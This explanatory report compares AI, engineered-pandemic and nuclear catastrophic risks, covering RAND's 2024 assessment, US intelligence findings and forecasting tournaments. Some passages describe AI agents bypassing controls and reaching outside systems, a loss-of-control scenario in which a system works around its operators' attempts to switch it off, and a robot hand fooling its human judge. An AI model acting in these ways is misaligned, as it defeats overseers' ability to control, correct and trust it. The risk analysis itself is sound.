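# AI, biological and nuclear catastrophic risks: how they interact and how they are assessed together

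## What do AI, biological and nuclear risks have in common?

Artificial intelligence (AI), engineered disease and nuclear weapons are all human-made and could cause harm worldwide. Nuclear weapons have posed this danger since the mid-twentieth century. Biological weapons are older, but advances in biotechnology could make it possible to create pathogens (disease-causing agents such as viruses and bacteria) worse than any in nature. AI is the most recent of the three dangers. Some researchers fear it as a danger in itself, while others worry mainly about how it could affect nuclear and biological risks.

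AI, biological and nuclear risks belong in one discussion because their worst outcomes could be comparably bad, and because AI may change the odds of nuclear war and of a man-made pandemic. Their sources have almost nothing in common physically. A warhead is a manufactured explosive, a pathogen multiplies in living hosts, and an AI model is a large computer file.

### Catastrophe, extinction and risk

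A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back human civilisation worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example through a collapse from which nobody recovers. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the world later rebuilt. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, trace both ideas in large part to alarm about the first nuclear weapons, although the terms only took hold in the 2000s.

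Researchers disagree on how severe an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the peer-reviewed survey *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

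The meaning of "existential" is just as unsettled. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the US Code, Congress reserved the word for outcomes that end in human extinction. Most researchers include other outcomes too, and Jehn and colleagues give a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example. The wider meaning requires some view of which futures are worth having, because without one nobody can say that humanity has lost its prospects. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that such abstract definitions hide moral and empirical assumptions, which then influence which risks people study and what policies they recommend. The Act's narrow definition avoids that problem. The Act also requires the US government to report on these risks every ten years, which led to the assessment that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024.

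A hazard is a source of harm, a threat is an actor with the intent and the means to cause harm, and a risk combines the likelihood of harm with its consequences. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) distinguishes threats from hazards in that only threats are aimed at something. A dangerous virus in a laboratory freezer is a hazard, and a group that wants to release it and could do so is a threat. The risk depends on how likely the group or a careless technician is to release the virus, and on how many people would then fall ill.

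DHS illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that the chance of someone attempting an attack on a facility is 5%, the chance that the guards fail to stop it is 10%, and the chance that the security equipment then fails too is 30%. The chance of a successful attack is the product:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

A natural disaster could also damage the same facility, and DHS estimates the chance of that at 20%. Together, the two causes give a probability of damage of about 20.1%. A new development can therefore raise the total by increasing one of the factors in an existing chain or by adding a new cause. People worry that AI could do both.

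### What makes nuclear weapons and pathogens catastrophic

The most important properties are the scale and speed of the harm, who can hold the weapon, and whether the harm spreads by itself.

A nuclear exchange could be over within hours, but the most credible way it could lead to a global catastrophe is through its effects on the climate over the following years. Smoke from burning cities, industrial sites and oilfields would reach the upper atmosphere and dim the sunlight, crops would fail, and famine would follow even in countries that were not attacked. Scientists call this nuclear winter, and they dispute how severe it would be, though not that the cities themselves would be devastated. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts two modelling studies. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between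 Russia and the United States, while Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted less soot and a milder outcome.

Few actors can start a nuclear war. By the 2023 count that ÓhÉigeartaigh uses, about 12,500 warheads existed, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia and the United States held nearly 90% of the 2023 total. Fallout and hunger can cross borders, but each further explosion requires another warhead and another order to fire it.

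A contagious pathogen can spread without any further human decision, because each infected person can infect others. A small release could therefore, in principle, have a worldwide effect, and the harm may build slowly before rising sharply. Gopal and colleagues (2023), whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises, describe a "wildfire" pandemic that disrupts food, water, power and policing, and a "stealth" pandemic in which an agent with a long incubation time reaches most of humanity before people notice it. Both would most likely begin with the accidental or deliberate release of a human-modified agent. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows how natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction.

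The number of people who could hold such a weapon is also harder to limit. States have run large biological weapons programmes, which the Biological Weapons Convention now prohibits, but progress in the life sciences keeps reducing the money, expertise and equipment a dangerous project needs. Groups that would want a global catastrophe are presumably rare, but they have existed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members, tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out deadly attacks with nerve agent, a chemical weapon. The case shows that an organised group with real intent can fail at the biology, but how reassuring that is depends on whether the missing skill stays hard to get.

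A biological catastrophe does not need an attacker either, so there can be a hazard without a threat, in the terms above. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life, because immune systems would probably fail to stop them.

### Frontier AI models and agents in late 2026

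An AI model is the trained component that predicts, classifies, decides or generates. An AI system is a model together with what surrounds it, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this distinction, which is important for weapons risks because a person who has the model itself can run it without the filter.

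Most concern is about general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by ability rather than by a fixed amount of computing power, so the boundary moves as models improve. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, uses software tools and adjusts as it goes, with little or no human oversight. It can write and run code, fill in forms, operate a database and hand work to other agents.

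AI agents have already acted outside the limits their developers intended. The World Internet Conference cites an incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026, in which one of its models bypassed controls and affected real infrastructure, and others at Anthropic, in which misconfigured tests let models reach outside systems. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they make it harder to treat an AI system's escape from its test environment as purely hypothetical.

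AI is difficult to place on the four properties. The speed and scale of any harm depend on what the model is connected to. Possession ranges from a model that one company runs on its own servers to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and the developer cannot take back. A model is easy to copy, unlike a warhead, but so far somebody still has to copy it, whereas a virus replicates itself. Several expert groups want governments to treat unauthorised self-replication by AI systems as a red line because it would remove that difference between AI and a virus.

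There is less evidence on AI's worst outcomes than on those of biological and nuclear risks. The World Internet Conference rates real-world exposure to catastrophic AI risk as limited and notes that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Its rating excludes military uses of AI, and so any effect they have on nuclear decisions. ÓhÉigeartaigh co-leads the programme that produced the rating, so it is not wholly independent of his survey. Definitions also differ, as the conference's glossary uses "catastrophic and existential risks" to refer mainly to loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, while the American statute covers everything from pandemics to supervolcanoes.

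### Three relations between AI and the older dangers

AI can be an amplifier, making a nuclear or biological catastrophe more likely or more severe. A small group without a trained virologist might get expert advice from a chatbot, and a government in a crisis might act on an AI system's mistaken reading of radar data. In the DHS calculation, an amplifier raises a factor in an existing chain. If it doubled the chance that the last barrier fails, the chance of a successful attack would double, and if it also doubled the number of attempts, the chance would quadruple. Members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists from several countries, warned in April 2026 that frontier models are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. This warning is based on expert judgement, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

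AI can also be a danger of its own through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A very capable system with a badly specified goal might treat its operators' attempts to switch it off as an obstacle and work around them. This adds a new cause to the DHS sum. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes it as the AI scenario most directly linked to human extinction, but notes that many research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely. Loss of control fits the usual vocabulary badly. Security analysts reserve "threat" for an adversary with intent, and engineers use "hazard" for things that fail, while an AI system that pursued its own aims against human resistance would have some features of each. Even for ordinary engineering purposes, it is unclear which hazardous events anyone should look for in a frontier model, according to *Clear,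 Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe.

Finally, nuclear and biological policy can serve as a model for governing AI. For example, an international agency could inspect AI developers as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Whether such a model suits AI is a separate question from how dangerous AI is. Even if AI greatly helped bioterrorists, nuclear inspections could be useless as a model because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. An inspection agency could also suit AI even if AI had no effect on nuclear stability.

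AI's roles as an amplifier of other risks and as a separate danger can combine in one event, since an AI system out of human control might cause harm using a pathogen or a weapon. One catastrophe can also leave the world more vulnerable to another. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expects that it would badly damage humanity's ability to respond to other threats. Jehn and colleagues report growing criticism that early work in the field studied large hazards one at a time and paid too little attention to societies' exposure, vulnerability and ability to respond.

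### The statement of May 2023

The best-known text to place the three risks side by side is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories had worked on nuclear issues, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

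The grammatical subject of the sentence is "mitigating", so the signatories are ranking together the work of reducing three risks. They do not claim that the risks are equally likely, arise in similar ways, or call for the same remedies. The word "other" does imply that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, is a risk on the scale of whole societies. But the sentence mentions extinction only in connection with AI, and describes pandemics and nuclear war only as societal-scale risks.

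Several news outlets read the statement as a comparison of dangers. Engadget's headline was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* reported the experts as claiming that AI "will be as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war", which drops both the uncertainty and the call for a global priority. TechTarget wrote that the statement "bluntly equates" the dangers. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for the Australian broadcaster ABC, kept to the text and described a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. Four articles are too few to show how common the misreading was, but journalists did not invent it, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was itself headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

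A government can reasonably give equal attention to two dangers that have nothing else in common, as many already do with earthquakes and terrorism. Giving AI the same priority as nuclear weapons therefore doesn't imply that it behaves like a bomb or needs the same kind of treaties. Sceptics who argue that AI is nothing like a bomb are correct, but this doesn't show that it deserves less priority.

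In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also drew on the nuclear example, saying that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. He did not specify what form the institutions should take. His premise is open to doubt, since ÓhÉigeartaigh points to rising tension between nuclear powers and to the non-renewal of arms treaties such as New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals.

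## What have official assessments of the three risks found?

Congress ordered the US government to assess pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous new technologies together in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act became law on 23 December 2022, five months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, the Senate bill would have created an interagency committee for the job. The final law gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief.

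The text of the Act, in *Title 6—Domestic Security*, lists six examples of threats: severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". Congress wanted separate expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of the combined risk over the next 30 years. It also wanted an analysis of the most worrying individual threats, with estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible", and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over ten years. The first report was due within a year.

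### How RAND assessed six hazards

DHS and FEMA gave the assessment to a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for DHS. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), carries a note that it does not necessarily reflect DHS's official opinion. RAND's team chose AI as the emerging technology to study and counted synthetic biology, the engineering of new or altered organisms, under pandemics.

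They reviewed the literature, running keyword searches in research databases and reading the unclassified work on each hazard. For all six hazards, they asked what could cause a catastrophe, what would follow, how the risk might change in the next decade and what could reduce it. They considered four kinds of consequences: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings. Because of the last two, an event can count as a catastrophe even if it kills few people. This is important for AI, because people could lose control of their institutions without anybody dying.

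The review relies on existing research, excludes classified intelligence, and concentrates on the direct effects of each hazard. Probabilities are not its main product, because the researchers judged the evidence too sparse and too different from one hazard to the next. Their list of tasks also omits the first item Congress asked for, the combined estimate for 30 years.

Their overall conclusion was that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the coming decade. The exceptions are supervolcanoes and asteroids, whose risk should stay constant or fall. The findings on AI, nuclear war and pandemics differ most in the evidence that supports them.

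| | AI | Nuclear war | Severe pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | Amplifies other catastrophes; could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and disempower people | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; losses of hundreds of trillions of dollars | Mass death and illness, with huge economic and social disruption |
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions about safety and use | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Human behaviour makes pandemics more likely, while science could make them less severe |
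| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable, but better studied than those of many other hazards | Strong for a rise in natural pandemics; little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Next decade | Growing, by an amount nobody can state with confidence | Growing | Growing |

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical phrase here, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. Any single figure would therefore be misleading.

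### Nuclear war and pandemics in the RAND assessment

RAND's summary lists human extinction, through severe ecological damage, among the possible results of a nuclear war, but its chapter on nuclear war concludes that no plausible use of past or present arsenals would cause extinction. If fifty weapons of 15 kilotons each hit every city of at least 10 million people, less than 165 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to affect the climate for long, even on worst-case assumptions. The asteroid impact that wiped out most dinosaurs put between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes there. The chapter, which gives its reasoning, is the better guide, although its conclusion holds only for arsenals like those that have existed. RAND considers it physically possible for a state to build an arsenal that threatened the whole species, but very unlikely that anyone would.

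The likelihood of nuclear war is far less settled than its effects. Martin Hellman, a mathematician, put the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%. In its table, RAND converts the central figure into about 54% by 2100. The same calculation gives roughly 21% for the low end of Hellman's range and 90% for the high end, so even one author using one method cannot establish whether war is fairly unlikely or very likely.

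RAND also used surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Specialists gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. For extinction through nuclear war, the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%. These figures differ from Hellman's partly because a war could be large without being a catastrophe on the scale the Institute asked about. RAND still expects the risk to rise, since the world's stockpiles are growing again after decades of cuts, China is expanding its arsenal and arms control has eroded.

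On pandemics, RAND had good grounds for expecting more natural outbreaks, because people travel more and come into closer contact with animals that carry disease. It had very little evidence for judging the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey, the worst pandemics would most likely come from those two sources.

### Why RAND calls AI an amplifier

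Willis and colleagues concluded that the risks of AI "can be understood primarily as an amplification of existing risks". Their premise is that AI, unlike an asteroid, a warhead or a virus, has no physical effect of its own and can cause a catastrophe only by changing what people or machines do.

This can happen in two ways. Malicious actors can use AI, for example to get technical information or to exploit a weakness that AI has introduced into another system, or AI can push an important system in a direction that nobody wanted. The second can happen without an attacker, and RAND researchers attribute it mostly to ordinary engineering failures. For example, designers have to reward an AI system for something measurable that stands in for their real goal. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to train a robot hand to grab a ball, with a person judging its success by eye.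 The robot learned to hover its hand between the ball and the camera, which made the judge think it had succeeded. AI systems can also fail when conditions differ from those in training, and adversaries can tamper with the data they learn from. These errors are often hard to detect and even harder to correct.

The paper describes three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A badly designed AI system inside nuclear command and control (the people, sensors and procedures through which states warn of attacks and order launches) might set off a weapon that nobody meant to use, though the paper rates this the least likely. It rates as much more likely that an AI system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would retaliate. A leader might also trust AI so much that they tried to destroy a rival's nuclear forces first. In all three cases, AI makes war more likely but does not make the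 explosions bigger.

For pandemics, they worry most about AI helping someone design a pathogen. They say AI would help such a person only to the extent that the information was not available elsewhere, and only if a lack of information was the main obstacle. Someone who already had the instructions but lacked laboratory skill would gain much less. Public discussion often leaves out these limits.

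In both cases, AI affects how likely the hazard is to happen, which is the hardest part to estimate, so the size of the effect is very hard to state. If AI raised the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, that would add 0.4 percentage points to the superforecasters' 4% but more than 5 points to Hellman's 54%. The same finding about AI could therefore seem minor or alarming, depending on an older disagreement about the baseline risk of nuclear war.

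The assessment was also more cautious than the word "amplifier" suggests. It identified ways in which AI could make things worse, but found "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's added effects would lead to global catastrophic risks in the period it considered, up to the mid-2030s. It also predicted that AI would help people detect and reduce other dangers, including pandemics, and recommended weighing AI's harms against such benefits.

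The finding depends partly on how RAND classifies risks. Its "existing risks" include slow-moving ones, such as the loss of human decision-making power. RAND therefore counts as amplification much of what other researchers call loss of control and treat as a danger specific to AI. Someone could accept all of RAND's evidence and still reasonably consider AI a separate catastrophic risk.

### Two AI risks on one chart

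The chart of hazards plots "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from "AI's effects on existing risks". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks, and it is unaligned if its goals conflict with human ones. The chart has two scales, one for how widely the consequences would spread and one for the quality of the evidence available to people managing the risk. According to a note beneath it, the chart shows qualitative judgements and involves no calculation.

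RAND's chapter on AI gives good reasons for the separation. Research on AI's effects on existing risks can draw on evidence about the older dangers, such as the physics of nuclear weapons, and on failures already measured in real AI systems. In one study, facial-analysis software misclassified up to 35.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. No comparable record exists for unaligned AGI. The 2024 chapter called AGI "not a well-defined concept" and reported disagreement over whether language models were a significant step towards it.

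RAND recommends that governments develop plans for the hazards that have adequate evidence behind them and fund research to reduce the uncertainty about the rest. For AI, its table of options includes building safe systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring AI after release and pausing development until safety protocols exist. The entry for response and recovery is "not applicable" because RAND considered the possible pathways and outcomes too uncertain. This fits unaligned AGI but is odd for AI that amplifies other risks. If AI helped somebody start a pandemic, the response would be mostly the same as for any other pandemic, and the same table has several suggestions for that, including faster development of vaccines and other treatments.

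### The plan that should follow

Besides ordering an assessment, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security, in *Title 6—Domestic Security*, to add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that infrastructure such as power, transport and health care is down, that state and local governments have been hit equally hard or can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy with a conflict to help much at home. These conditions would fit a nuclear war, or a pandemic bad enough to keep essential workers from turning up. The strategy covers survival and relief after the event, but not the prevention of a war or a dangerous AI system.

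The Act's timetable is weak because it sets no deadline for adding the annex. FEMA must run an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being added, and a report to Congress must follow within a year of the exercise, so the department can delay both by putting off the annex. The Act also gives the Secretary no new powers beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. RAND described its 2024 analysis as a foundation for meeting the Act's other requirements, so most of that work still lay ahead.

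On the Act's ten-year cycle, the next report is due in December 2033. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, since RAND estimates that the largest eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, but it is a long time to wait for AI. RAND's examples of AI models in 2024 included GPT-4, and its judgement that the evidence was inadequate applies to research published by then.

### What the intelligence agencies report

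The US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified assessment of threats every year. The latest *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) uses information up to 14 March 2026. The National Intelligence Council, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, prepared it with all the agencies. It is meant to warn Congress and officials about the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the next year.

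This assessment is very different from RAND's. The agencies can draw on secret sources that the public cannot check. They express likelihood in words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", without explaining in the published text how they reached each judgement. They concentrate on what adversaries intend and can do, so in the terms of the DHS lexicon they study threats more than hazards. The document has no section on pandemics.

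AI has its own section under technological challenges, alongside quantum computing. The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century and write mostly about competition, above all with China. They expect China to try to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. They report that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They say that people must keep control of the machines, and that engineers need to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before militaries and intelligence agencies adopt such uses widely.

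The section on weapons of mass destruction does not mention AI. The agencies expect countries to keep modernising and expanding their arsenals. Elsewhere they project that the number of missiles threatening the United States, both nuclear and conventional, will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They think that China, North Korea and Russia probably still know how to produce and use traditional biological agents. Most states with chemical or biological programmes have developed these weapons for limited purposes such as targeted killings, which would cause far less harm than a global pandemic. The agencies warn that advances in dual-use biotechnology, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm, could lead to new biological threats or accidental releases. Their examples include gene editing and bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, which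 is the section's closest reference to AI.

The closest the 2026 text comes to linking the risks is a remark in its AI section that AI could "aid in weapons and systems design". The agencies do not specify which weapons, and the phrase could as easily mean drones as pathogens. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the last three editions and found that the 2024 text had raised the possibility of AI helping to develop new chemical weapons. The 2026 text gives AI much more prominence overall but makes no such connection.

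The omission does not show that the agencies looked into the link and dismissed it. They may have kept the subject for the classified briefings that the council offers to policymakers. The one-year horizon might also partly explain the omission, but the agencies look a decade ahead when they think it matters, as they did in the missile forecast. Different people may also have written the AI and weapons sections, each keeping to their own subject.

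The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, went a little further than the written assessment when she presented it to the Senate on 18 March. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, warned of machines "that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Nothing in the written assessment comes as close to describing loss of control, although she told the senators that she was conveying the agencies' views and not her own. The same phrase appears in the prepared version, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The only dated AI incident she described was a data extortion case in August 2025, which did not involve nuclear or biological weapons. The attackers used an AI tool against targets that included health services and governments.

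### Where the assessments agree

RAND and the intelligence agencies agree that the danger from nuclear weapons is growing, that arms control is in trouble, that advances in biology could create new kinds of disease threat, and that people need to stay in control of AI. Neither gives a probability for an AI catastrophe. Their agreement is not always independent, because RAND read the public literature, some of which comes from governments, and both would have seen the public evidence that arms control is decaying.

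RAND and the agencies differ on whether AI changes the biological and nuclear risks. RAND's main finding about AI concerns its effect on those risks, while the agencies' published text mentions it only in a few words about weapons design. Most of the difference probably comes from their different aims. RAND's team looked for any plausible way a catastrophe could occur, including mechanisms nobody had yet used. The agencies looked for adversaries likely to act soon, so they would be unlikely to list AI-assisted pandemics without evidence that somebody was attempting one.

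The two kinds of knowledge would be more useful together. RAND's review could not use secret intelligence about who is seeking biological weapons, and that is one of the facts most needed to judge how much AI might add to the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cannot fill that gap either, because it covers only general-purpose AI. Congress could have brought the two together in the 2022 Act, but the Act's list of officials whom DHS and FEMA must involve omits the Director of National Intelligence. The list does include officials from the FBI, the State Department and NASA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA may add others.

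## Can the probabilities of the three risks be compared or added?

Congress asked for one estimate of the combined risk over 30 years, but RAND did not provide one. Forecasters and researchers have published many figures for the separate risks, but these can be ranked only if they describe the same outcome over the same years. Adding them also requires knowing how much the risks overlap. AI risk overlaps with biological and nuclear risk wherever AI amplifies them.

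### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count how often the event has happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Even this figure assumes that modern societies are no more fragile than earlier ones, which other researchers doubt.

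For pandemics, the historical record is shorter and harder to interpret. Williams, summarising the biological forecasts from a tournament held in 2022, reports that forecasters most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 would be about 20% to 24%. Most forecasters gave a lower probability because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. For biological weapons, most counted only attacks that had killed enough people to meet the question's threshold, which gave a rate of zero for most kinds of attack. A historical rate of zero is a poor forecast, because an attack can be possible even if nothing like it has happened before.

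Engineers estimate the probability of rare events by breaking them into more common ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first fault and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts then assign a probability to every branch and calculate the total. This works for a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways it can fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI system.

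When researchers have neither a record nor a reliable model, they ask people for their judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war. Williams lists six published estimates of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster caused by disease, ranging from 0.01% to 3.3%. Differences in definitions and dates explain some of this roughly 300-fold spread, but hardly all of it.

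### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more careful estimates. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams, where they could read each other's forecasts, argue and revise their own. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast, along with plausible cases for higher and lower ones.

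The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. This rewards people for understanding the other group's views, but it doesn't test whether either group is right.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The medians in the first two rows of this table come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, and from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, which covers the nuclear results.

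| Chance by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The organisers kept catastrophic pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared the discussion might spread dangerous information. They asked about these pathogens in surveys before and after the tournament, which did not collect written reasons. In the second survey, superforecasters gave a median of 0.8% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 and 1% for one from a natural pathogen. Only seven biological risk experts answered that survey, far too few to represent their profession. According to Williams, they put the chance of extinction from any pathogen at 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters'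 0.012%.

The ranking of the risks changes with the severity of the outcome. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Uncertainty about nuclear winter was a major reason for disagreement over nuclear extinction. The experts' figures are harder to rank because the 12% for AI comes from AI experts and the 8% for nuclear weapons from nuclear experts, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

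### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. One explanation is that they disagreed about how soon very capable AI would arrive. A survey after the tournament tested this by asking participants to suppose that, by 2070, AI existed that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times higher, so timing explains only part of the disagreement.

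Much of the rest concerned how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Others replied that many methods were possible, including biological and nuclear weapons, and that an AI system might only need to succeed once.

The participants' backgrounds may also have affected the results. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* picked out relevant details from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly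 on questions that resolved within two years. Participants who gave a high estimate for AI also tended to give high ones for biology and nuclear weapons, so some apparent disagreements about AI might reflect how much participants worry in general.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

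The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it asked for percentages. Professional forecasters are probably less prone to this, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much. This effect is a good reason to read a figure such as 0.074% as "well below 1%".

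### What later surveys have changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025. This weakens the argument for automatically trusting the superforecasters' lower risk estimates, but it doesn't support the experts' higher ones. Accuracy on questions about 2025 is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments suit this subject poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including some about nuclear weapons and major disease outbreaks.

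A newer survey covers nuclear war alone. Open Nuclear Network (2024), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk, describes it as the largest systematic survey of experts on the subject. It asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the earlier tournament. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, and interpolating linearly between their figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 1.5% by 2045. But a catastrophe in 2022 meant more than 800 million deaths, 80 times the new threshold. Any war that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the newer estimate should have been higher unless the risk had fallen. The two groups may have included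 different people, and the questions differed in other ways. Still, the mismatch shows that medians from separate surveys can contradict each other even when the forecasters in both have good records.

### Adding the risks without counting twice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century at 3%, an engineered pandemic at 2% and an AI catastrophe at 4%. These add up to 9%. But suppose one percentage point of the AI figure is pandemics that people cause with AI's help, and half a point is nuclear wars that AI helps to start. The sum counts those events twice, because they are also in the pandemic and nuclear figures. If nothing else overlaps, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.5%.

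| Catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war without AI's involvement | 2.5% |
| Nuclear war with AI's involvement | 0.5% |
| Engineered pandemic without AI's involvement | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic with AI's involvement | 1% |
| AI catastrophe of any other kind | 2.5% |
| At least one catastrophe | 7.5% |

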